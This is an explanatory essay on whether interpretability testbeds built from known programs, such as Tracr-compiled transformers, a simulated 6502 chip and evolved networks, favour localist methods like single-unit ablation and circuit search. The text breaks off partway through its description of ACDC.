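# Do ground-truth testbeds built from non-learned programs favour localist interpretability methods?

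## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody specifies in advance how it will work. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, and researchers then have to find out what algorithm, if any, the weights implement. They have many methods for doing this, but it is much less clear how good those methods are.

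In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. They say that testing needs to improve, and point to interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues explain in *InterpBench* (2024), a procedure for checking claimed mechanisms is valid only if it separates true ones from false ones, and nobody knows the true ones in the models that people care about. Researchers have dealt with this basic obstacle in two ways. Some compare a method's answer with a mechanism that people worked out by hand, which takes a lot of work and may be wrong. Others build a network to contain a mechanism they already know.

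Researchers who build a network have ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the mechanism inside it, and they can check a method's answer against that knowledge. A testbed is a system with ground truth on which people try out interpretability methods. In programs that people write, a variable has a name and a place, an operation happens once, and a tidy programmer keeps no spare copies. Tools such as Tracr turn written code directly into a network's weights, and the resulting network may have the same structure as the program. A method that expects to find each variable or operation in one place may then do well for a reason that does not carry over to networks shaped by training. Sharkey and colleagues worry more generally that a field confined to toy models will reward methods that fail to generalize. The question is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from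 November 2026, lists shared benchmarks among the things the field lacks and does not settle whether there is an objective ground truth for explanations of a network.

### Features and where they sit

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. One entry in the list is a neuron, or more neutrally a unit or dimension. The components of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. They all read from and add to the same running list of numbers, called the residual stream.

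A feature is a variable that the network represents, for example whether the current word is a name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions of the term and were not confident in any of them. Their working picture of how a feature shows up in a network has been more useful than the definitions. Each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ in the space of activations, and when several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

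A representation is basis-aligned if each of those directions lies along a single coordinate, so that one neuron carries one feature. MLP layers make this more likely because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate all its activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the network's outputs would stay the same even though the coordinates had changed. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

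Superposition, by contrast, means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. (The formal test is that the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* has no inverse.) Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rarely active features are seldom active at the same time. Features can also fail to line up with neurons without superposition, as the worked example below will show.

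### Circuits, ablations and swaps

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to carry out some task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph with at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. They add that a full explanation also needs a mapping from the circuit's activations to the variables of some algorithm. Testbeds have mostly evaluated the circuit rather than the mapping. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) criticises Tracr and two collections built on it for testing whether a method finds the circuit but not whether anyone can state what its parts do.

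Most evidence about circuits comes from interfering with the network as it runs. In ablation, researchers replace a part's activation to remove its contribution, then measure how much the output changes. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compare the three usual replacements: zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, and its activation on some other input (resampling). None of these is neutral. The rest of the network may never have received a zero from that part during training. The average can also be a value that never occurs in practice. For example, if two neurons' activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

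An interchange intervention is a more exact use of resampling. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces some activation with its value on a chosen source input, and observes the output. A hypothesis that this activation stores a certain variable predicts what the output should become. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the output matches this prediction.

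### One bit, stored in different ways

A very small network can show how much the effect of an intervention depends on the way the network stores a variable. Let the output equal a bit *v*, and let *v* = 1. In the simplest network, one unit holds *v* and the output copies it. In the second, two units each hold *v*/2 and the output adds them. In the third, two units each hold all of *v* and the output takes the larger value. All three networks behave identically. The table gives the change in output from setting units to zero. Its last column gives the change from copying only the first unit's value from the run with *v* = 1 into a run with *v* = 0.

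| How the network stores *v* | Zero the first unit | Zero the second unit | Zero both | Restore the first unit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit (the second is idle) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half in each of two units, added | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A full copy in each, larger one taken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who removes units one at a time will conclude that neither copy has anything to do with *v*. This happens because of redundancy, which means that several parts can do the same job, so removing one changes little. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the philosophy of causation, whose standard example is two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one rock had been thrown, so on a simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it. In a variant called preemption, the second part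 stays inactive until the first one fails. Ablation then finds the first part but misses its backup, unless the researcher searches again with the first part already removed.

The last column shows one solution, which is to restore parts as well as remove them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the added halves an ADDER gate and the two copies an OR gate. They show that removing parts fully recovers ADDER gates but not OR gates, while restoring parts recovers both. But restoring misses AND gates, where the output needs both units at once, because putting back only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures and combine the results. They also note that most methods for finding circuits rely on removal alone.

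How much this matters in practice depends on how often networks keep true copies. Mueller thought in 2024 that several causes of one effect in a network usually add up, as in the second row, and that strict duplicates had not yet been found in large language models. Contributions that add up are easier to find, but a search can still miss them if its threshold is too high. For example, a search that keeps only parts with an effect above 0.6 would discard both halves of *v*.

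If we add a second bit, *u*, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the first unit holds (*v* − *u*)/√2 and the second holds (*v* + *u*)/√2. Both bits can still be recovered. The sum of the two units divided by √2 gives *v*, and the second minus the first, divided by √2, gives *u*. There is also no superposition, because there are two dimensions for two variables. But when *v* = 1 and *u* = 0, setting the first unit to zero changes the decoded values of both *v* and *u* to 0.5. When *v* = 1 and *u* = 1, the same ablation has no effect, because the first unit is already zero.

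Swapping single units works no better. Suppose the base input has *v* = 1, *u* = 0, the source has *v* = 0, *u* = 1, and the goal is to change *v* alone. Overwriting the first unit with its source value changes both variables. Overwriting the second changes neither, since it has the same value on both inputs. Rotating the units back by 45 degrees, swapping the coordinate that now holds *v*, and rotating forward again changes *v* alone.

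Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a version with a proper task in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their network computes "*p* and *q*" correctly on all four inputs, but its two hidden units hold the values of *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose *p* is false and *q* is true, and the first unit's value is replaced with its value from an input where both are true. If that unit stored *p*, the answer should become true, but the network outputs about −0.26, which counts as false. If the rotation is undone before swapping, every such swap gives the right answer. A researcher who tested only the original units would therefore reject a correct account of the network.

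### Four assumptions behind one word

Geiger and colleagues used "localist" for methods that assume an algorithm's variables correspond to separate groups of neurons. The word has since broadened to cover at least four different assumptions.

The narrowest is that each neuron carries one variable. The rotated pair breaks it, and so does any layer in superposition.

A coarser assumption is that each component performs one operation and each operation happens in one component. This can hold when the narrower assumption fails. For example, an attention head may perform a single operation while the numbers inside it are thoroughly mixed, and a method that treats the head as one unit will not detect the mixing. The coarser assumption fails if the halves of *v* are in two different heads.

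Another assumption is that removing a part that matters, while leaving everything else alone, will have a visible effect. Whether this holds depends on how the output combines its sources, regardless of how neatly each source is stored. For example, the two copies of *v* are stored in units that each hold only one variable, yet single ablations miss both copies.

The last assumption is that there is one small circuit to find. With two copies of *v*, either unit alone reproduces the output, so there are two smallest circuits and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one. Méloux and colleagues show that such ties also occur in trained networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exactly one of two inputs is true" using two hidden layers of three neurons. They found many circuits that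 reproduced its behaviour without error, several valid readings of a single circuit, and two different algorithms that each passed the interchange test perfectly. A testbed with a written answer key breaks such ties in favour of the circuit its builder put in. That is fair for the testbed's own network, but it doesn't test methods on cases where the tie is real.

### Where the methods stand

Neuron-level methods study which inputs activate a single neuron and what changes when that neuron is removed. They are attractive because, if neurons could be understood this way, one could read a network's weights much as one reads a program. As *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes, this is difficult because each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that vary with context.

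Component-level and edge-level methods search for circuits. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) goes through the connections between components and drops those whose removal barely changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effects from gradients, without running the network once for every connection. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches many parts on and off together. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a search like ACDC or a learned mask will keep one of two redundant copies, while EAP will miss both.

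Direction-finding methods search for directions rather than individual units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary, without a hypothesis about what the directions mean. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, starts from a hypothesis, which the researcher supplies as an algorithm. Gradient descent is then used to search for a rotation of the activations under which swapping values in the network has the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. DAS would solve the 45-degree example. These methods still tend to work at one chosen place, typically a single layer, and Sharkey and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to apply SAEs to a representation spread across several attention heads.

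Parameter-decomposing methods split up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for pieces that add up to the original weights. They want each input to need as few pieces as possible and each piece to be as simple as possible. A piece may run through many neurons and several layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They also made the test stricter by requiring that the pieces an input does not need be removable in any combination, including those an adversary picks to do the most damage.

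| Family | One variable per neuron | One operation per component | Single removals show effects | One small circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-level | Yes | No | Yes, when it uses ablation | No |
| Component and edge-level | No | Yes | Mostly; learned masks less so | Usually |
| Direction-finding | No | Partly: the variable must be readable at the chosen place | For DAS, yes: a copy elsewhere can hide the effect of a swap | No |
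| Parameter-decomposing | No | No | No | Partly: few pieces per input |

Every family makes at least one of the four assumptions. Even the last assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on a given input, and because it favours using few pieces, it would probably treat one of the two copies of *v* as unneeded. "Localist" is therefore a matter of degree, and a testbed could suit one assumption while being neutral on the others.

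### What it would mean to favour a method

Suppose localist methods score well on a testbed and worse on networks that training has shaped. That would be some evidence of favour, but the comparison is awkward because the scores differ in kind. With a known circuit one can compute AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary networks come with no list of true connections. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that covers both situations, fall back there on faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own:

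faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A 0.9 on one scale has no fixed relation to a 0.9 on the other. Also, if every method did worse on learned networks, this would show only that the testbed was easy. If the testbed favoured localist methods, their scores would have to drop more than those of the other methods.

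A changed ranking is better evidence, since a ranking does not depend on the score's units. If ACDC beat DAS at some task on compiled networks and lost to it on trained ones, the choice of testbed would have decided the winner. But the scoring alone could cause such a flip, so that explanation has to be ruled out. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had produced on pretrained language models, and compared each pair's faithfulness with how well the circuits matched the model's answers on fresh prompts. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse match in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. This rate also depends on the type of ablation. On a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, using circuits that Geng and colleagues had made by editing a published one, it rose from 4.4 per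 cent under resampling to 53.4 per cent under zero ablation.

Finally, a testbed can favour some methods by making it impossible to test others. InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues say they left SAEs out of their comparison because each model performs a single task and so has too few features to show superposition, which SAEs are designed to handle. Tables of results don't show this bias, because the excluded methods have no scores. A testbed can also disadvantage a method without excluding it. If the testbed stores every variable only once, a method designed to find both copies of a variable gains nothing from that ability, and any spurious copies it reports count against it.

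## A simulated microprocessor studied with neuroscience methods

Neuroscientists have many methods for studying the brain but, like interpretability researchers, they lack ground truth. Biologists have illustrated this problem with machines that people do understand. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, suggested that biologists would study a radio by collecting many identical ones, shooting them with metal particles at short range, and noting which damaged components went with which faults. His standard for understanding a radio was being able to fix a broken one. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those with faulty video and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that video needs the card, but she still doesn't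 know how a computer works.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip whose design they knew and compared the results with that design.

### The chip, and what would count as understanding it

The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had photographed the silicon of several chips and worked out the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A simulator based on this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment, so Jonas and Kording had complete data and could interfere with any transistor.

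The study treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. The chip started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds, or about 250 frames.

Computer science students learn what a good explanation of a processor looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then moves on to the next. An instruction might tell the arithmetic unit to add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any method would lead a researcher towards this hierarchy. They judged each result against what they knew of the chip but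 didn't turn the hierarchy into a score, so their study can show that a method misleads but cannot rank methods.

### Removing one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists call damage to part of a brain a lesion, and a lesion study is a form of ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
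|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(These groups add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that each of the 186 transistors that stopped a single game is specific to that game, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that have nothing to do with any particular game. A neuroscientist who found the equivalent in a brain might make this mistake, which here would mean calling one of them a Donkey Kong transistor.

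A toy chip with an adder, a comparator and a shifter shows how the mistake arises. Game A uses the adder and the comparator before its first frame, while game B uses the adder and the shifter. Breaking the adder stops both games, but breaking the comparator stops only game A. The comparator therefore looks specific to game A, although it only compares numbers and a third game may well need it too.

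The choice of lesion can also affect the result, as with the replacement values discussed earlier. If a transistor was going to be on throughout the start-up anyway, forcing it on changes nothing, whereas forcing it off might stop the game. Some of the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors could be of this kind, and others may matter only after the first frame.

### Looking for patterns in the activity

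Jonas and Kording also tried methods that involve no damage. They counted each time a transistor switched on as a "spike", the equivalent of a nerve cell firing. They then plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. A few transistors had strong tuning, but none of the five that they show is directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. Artificial networks can have the same problem. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) found that, because of later processing, a unit's activity may not reflect how much it contributes to the result.

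Methods that combined many transistors produced results that closely resembled brain data. Pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, but when Jonas and Kording looked at 64 transistors at once, treating them as independent gave badly wrong predictions of how often many of them would spike together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells. Jonas and Kording also averaged activity over regions of the chip to imitate the "local field potentials" that electrodes record in brains, and found rhythms that differed from region to region. Some neuroscientists think that such rhythms help brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are side effects of the computation.

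The regional averages were also tested for Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the past of both signals predicts the second signal's future better than the second signal's past alone. The analysis correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that collects the results of arithmetic) and that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits. But for Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

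The last method, non-negative matrix factorization, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a table of activity *X* (transistors by time steps) as a product *WH*, where *H* holds a few time courses and *W* gives the amount of each one in each transistor's activity. Neither *W* nor *H* contains negative numbers. This is the method in the study most similar to a sparse autoencoder, which also rewrites activity as sums of learned patterns. Jonas and Kording extracted six components and compared them with 25 signals of known purpose. One component closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

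These are real variables, and no single-transistor method in the study found anything comparable. But Jonas and Kording had help that a neuroscientist would lack. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could name the components only because they already had the list of 25 signals. Even with the names, we learn little about how the chip processes information, since knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory doesn't explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording suggest that the method fell short because the games exercised only a narrow range of the chip's states, the method is linear while transistors are not, and it cannot represent a hierarchy.

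### Matching the part removed to the function tested

A small team of engineers designed the chip, and one can point to the area of silicon that holds each register or the arithmetic unit. The most localist experiment still produced the most misleading result, although the chip seems ideal for methods that look for functions in particular places. Localist methods therefore don't automatically work well on systems that people designed.

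The lesion study failed because it paired a very small part with a very broad behaviour. Starting Donkey Kong uses nearly every operation the processor has, and each operation uses many transistors. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled exactly which instruction it was executing. Removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might also help by separating graphics from other functions, although they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it.

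Later work with the same simulator supports this diagnosis. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) again perturbed single transistors, but recorded which other transistors changed state within the next half-cycle of the clock. In one stretch of activity, about 300 of 36,000 pairs had such a link. They then trained a transformer on half of the chip's transistors to recognise linked pairs from normal activity alone, and tested it on the other half. It outperformed Granger causality and other standard methods. The ground truth for this benchmark comes from single-transistor interventions, which had misled researchers about games but are suitable here because the question is about one transistor's immediate effect on another.

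This answer key has its own localist slant. If two transistors each suffice to keep a third one on, perturbing either one alone leaves the third on, so the key shows no link. Wang and Kording also kept only one of any group of transistors with identical activity, which reduced duplication in the test. They had to measure the direction of influence because the chip's wiring diagram doesn't distinguish causes from effects, and they left out duplicates because including them would have made the experiment larger without adding much information.

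### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains have randomness, redundancy and robustness that a processor lacks, and that evolution differs greatly from design by a few engineers. But they argue that the chip should be easier to understand, because it is smaller, has one type of transistor rather than hundreds of types of neuron, and lets researchers run any experiment. They see it as a "sieve for ideas" because a good method for understanding brains should also help with a processor, and researchers can test whether it does with unlimited data. Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger chips.

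The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), some people at a workshop where Jonas presented it said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have many circuits that can step in when others fail, and that a chip can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware".

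The first of these objections does little to defend lesion studies. Backup circuits make single removals harder to interpret, as the example of the two copies of *v* showed, so lesion studies should work less well on a brain than on a chip. The point about software is stronger. Donkey Kong's program is stored in memory outside the processor, so none of the processor's transistors could have been specific to that game. A trained neural network stores what it has learned about a task in its own weights, and one of its components could in principle serve only that task. The absence of game-specific transistors is therefore weak evidence about whether neural networks have task-specific parts.

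Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using trained networks as the test system instead, as do Lindsay and Bau in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. Researchers can record everything in an artificial network and make any intervention, as they can with a simulated chip, but the network's basic properties are closer to those of a brain. Nobody knows in advance what algorithm the network has learned, which Lindsay considers an advantage because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. If they choose test systems that are easy to understand, they also risk developing methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect.

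That is close to the worry about testbeds built from written programs, but Lindsay's solution does not use a known correct answer. Lindsay would instead credit a method first for giving an interpretable result, then for suggesting a specific experiment, and finally for correctly predicting its outcome. This makes the method's score depend on the choice of experiment. If the experiment is a single ablation, a correct claim about one of two redundant copies will fail the test.

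### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blamed Jonas and Kording's result on removing only one part at a time. To test this, they used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. The algorithm selected both the wiring and the weights, so that human design would not bias the network's organization. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

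Removing neurons one at a time suggested that neuron 0 hardly mattered. Yet removing the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced the contradiction to how neuron 0 is wired. It is the output for "do nothing", and an input neuron excites it while its connection to itself suppresses it. If only the self-connection is removed, neuron 0 takes over and the player freezes. If the whole neuron is removed, or both the self-connection and the excitatory input, play continues normally. Neuroscientists have seen this pattern in brains and call it a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury reverses the damage from the first.

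Their alternative was multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which removes parts in many combinations. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among the members. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the parts in the set *S* are working. Then the value of part *i* is

*γ*ᵢ = average over all orderings of [*v*(parts before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(parts before *i*)]

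*γ*ᵢ is the average change when *i* is put back, taken over every possible order of putting the parts back one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag also computed an interaction for pairs of connections, defined as the contribution of the two together minus what each contributes while the other is missing. A negative result means that their contributions overlap, and a positive one means that they do more together than separately.

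The table shows these measures for the added halves and the full copies of *v* from the earlier example, and for a simplified version of the Space Invaders network in which normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0.

| Pair of parts | Loss from removing each alone | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, added | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Two full copies | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
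| The loop, and the input it suppresses | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | +1 |

The Shapley value detects both copies, which single removals miss. It doesn't distinguish copies from halves on its own, but the interaction between the two elements does. In the real network, too, the loop had a large positive Shapley value and the exciting input a negative one, and their positive interaction was the strongest of any pair.

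Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their network as a ground-truth model, but they knew only its complete wiring beforehand and had to work out its mechanism. Their best evidence for the Shapley ranking is that it led them to an arrangement they could confirm by watching the neurons' activity. It is also unclear whether the method would have solved the chip study's problem. In the toy machine with the adder and the comparator, the comparator contributes to game A and not to game B, regardless of which other parts are missing.

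Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every combination of parts, so in practice researchers test a sample. Fakhar and Hilgetag needed around 70,000 combinations for their tiny network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 blocks called experts, which uses only some of them for each word. The computation took nearly nine days on one GPU. One early expert mattered for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities, much as the chip's adders are used in every game. On school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, and removing a single important expert lowered it by about as much.

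Dixit and colleagues found that the training procedure affected how widely the work of recognising handwritten digits was spread across a small network's neurons. They trained networks of 200 hidden neurons with and without regularization, a penalty that keeps weights small. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced the regularized networks' accuracy to chance, but the unregularized ones still got half the digits right. Regularization had concentrated the work in a few neurons, many of which contributed to recognising several digits. As with the chip's transistors, a neuron's importance for recognising a 9 doesn't reveal what it computes. Dixit and colleagues say their method measures what a unit contributes without explaining how.

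## Transformers compiled from a written program

A compiled transformer has its program in its weights, unlike Jonas and Kording's chip, which ran programs stored elsewhere. A compiler calculates those weights from a short program, without any training, so anyone who has the program knows what each part of the network does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced *Tracr*, the compiler that most of this research uses. The suspicion that these testbeds favour localist methods is easy to examine here, because the compiler's designers decided where every variable would go.

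### A programming language shaped like a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021. The main kind of variable in RASP is the sequence operation, or s-op, which has one value for each position in the input. RASP has two built-in s-ops: *tokens*, which holds the input symbols, and *indices*, which holds their positions. For the input "x a c x", *indices* is 0, 1, 2, 3.

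An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, multiplying *indices* by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9. Two instructions, *select* and *aggregate*, together move information between positions. *Select* compares two s-ops and produces a grid of ones and zeros that marks which positions each position reads from. *Aggregate* then averages an s-op over the selected positions. The pair corresponds roughly to an attention head, with the grid as its attention pattern.

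Lindner and colleagues use a program called frac_prevs as their main example. At each position, it computes the fraction of symbols so far, including the current one, that are "x".

| Line of code | What it computes | Result for "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Whether this symbol is an x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Which positions to average over | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones |
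| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | The average of is_x over those positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the "c", for instance, the program selects "x", "a" and "c", where is_x is 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 1/3.

### From three lines of code to a network

Tracr turns a program into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each variable can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. A categorical variable will need one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable needs only one dimension, which holds the number.
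3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed parts. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which for categorical variables works as a lookup table. A select and its aggregate become an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each one comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It lays out the residual stream, giving each variable a subspace at right angles to all the others and reserving that subspace through the whole network.
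6. It writes out the weight matrices.

For frac_prevs, this produces a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the symbols, the positions, a start-of-sequence marker, and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The network alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers, starting with attention. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the is_x dimension, and a head in the second attention layer then writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the frac_prevs dimension.

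A real attention head cannot give a position zero weight, because its softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Tracr therefore sets the scores very far apart. At the "c", each of the three selected positions has a score of 100, the start marker has 50 and the final "x" has 0. Each selected position gets a weight of *e*¹⁰⁰/(3*e*¹⁰⁰ + *e*⁵⁰ + 1), which is almost exactly 1/3. If a program selects no positions, the start marker gets nearly all the weight.

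### Where the localism comes from

The localism of the finished network comes from several separate design choices, which help different methods.

| Design choice | In frac_prevs | Methods it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| An orthogonal subspace for each variable | is_x and frac_prevs never interfere | Neuron-level and direction-finding |
| Variables lie on coordinate axes | is_x is a single number in a single dimension | Neuron-level |
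| One component per operation | One MLP computes is_x and one head computes the fraction | Component and edge-level |
| No spare copies of an operation | Nothing takes over if the head is removed | Any method that relies on single ablations |
| Mostly zero weights | Idle layers contribute exactly nothing | Edge-level, and methods that read weights directly |

Although the model has no spare copies that could take over a computation, it does hold some information twice. After the MLP runs, both is_x and the input dimension for "x" show whether the current symbol is an "x". A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from activations, would succeed on either. But the attention head takes its values only from is_x, so the input dimension does not compensate if is_x is wiped.

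Others who build transformers by hand have made similar choices for convenience. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a comparable system that could use distributed codes, but its current version is fully local so that each component's computation is easy to read. Such readable codes are inefficient. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) reports an attempt to build a solver for logic problems in Tracr, where an operation on two categorical variables needed a lookup table of every combination of their values. Such limitations led the researchers to write their own tool.

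### Rotating the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that placing variables on coordinate axes is unrealistic and makes compiled models easy to interpret by inspection. They suggest rotating the residual stream for anyone who wants to hide the variables. One can work out with simple algebra which methods the rotation would affect.

Let *R* be the rotation and *R*ᵀ its inverse, which components now apply to whatever they read from the residual stream. A component that used to write the vector *y* now writes *Ry*, and any later component receives *R*ᵀ*Ry* = *y*, so the network's outputs stay the same.

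Suppose *R* mixes the is_x and frac_prevs dimensions by 45 degrees, like the bits *v* and *u* in the earlier example. At the last position of "x a c x", is_x is 1 and frac_prevs is 1/2, so the rotated dimensions hold about 0.35 and 1.06. Setting the first to zero changes both decoded variables to 0.75. A neuron-level method would find that neither dimension matches a program variable.

Rotation doesn't change the effect of ablating the whole attention head. The head's output vector becomes zero, and a rotated zero vector is still zero, so later components receive what they would have received after the same ablation in the original network: is_x is still 1 and the fraction is 0. Replacing the head's output with its average, or with its value on another input, also has the same effect as before the rotation. Each connection between components therefore keeps its measured importance, and a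 search over heads and edges returns the same circuit. Probes, SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS) don't depend on the axes either, since they look for directions. In the unrotated network, DAS doesn't need to learn a rotation because the variables already lie along separate coordinates.

Rotation would also leave the MLPs' hidden neurons unchanged. In a compiled lookup table, these neurons represent particular input values or combinations of values, so neuron-level methods could still work on them.

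Making the network harder for component-level methods would require a different change, such as splitting an operation between components. For example, a compiler could replace the head in frac_prevs with two heads that have the same attention pattern and each write half of the fraction. The output would be the same, but removing either head would halve the answer. A testbed can therefore stop favouring neuron-level methods and still favour component-level ones.

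### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to automate the slowest part of circuit research, which is testing connections one by one. Their algorithm, ACDC, needs a set of inputs on which the network performs a task, a set of corrupted inputs, a measure *D* of how far the circuit's outputs are from the full network's, and a threshold *τ*. It starts with the whole network as its candidate circuit and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges in turn, replaces what the edge carries with a corrupted value, and removes the edge for good if

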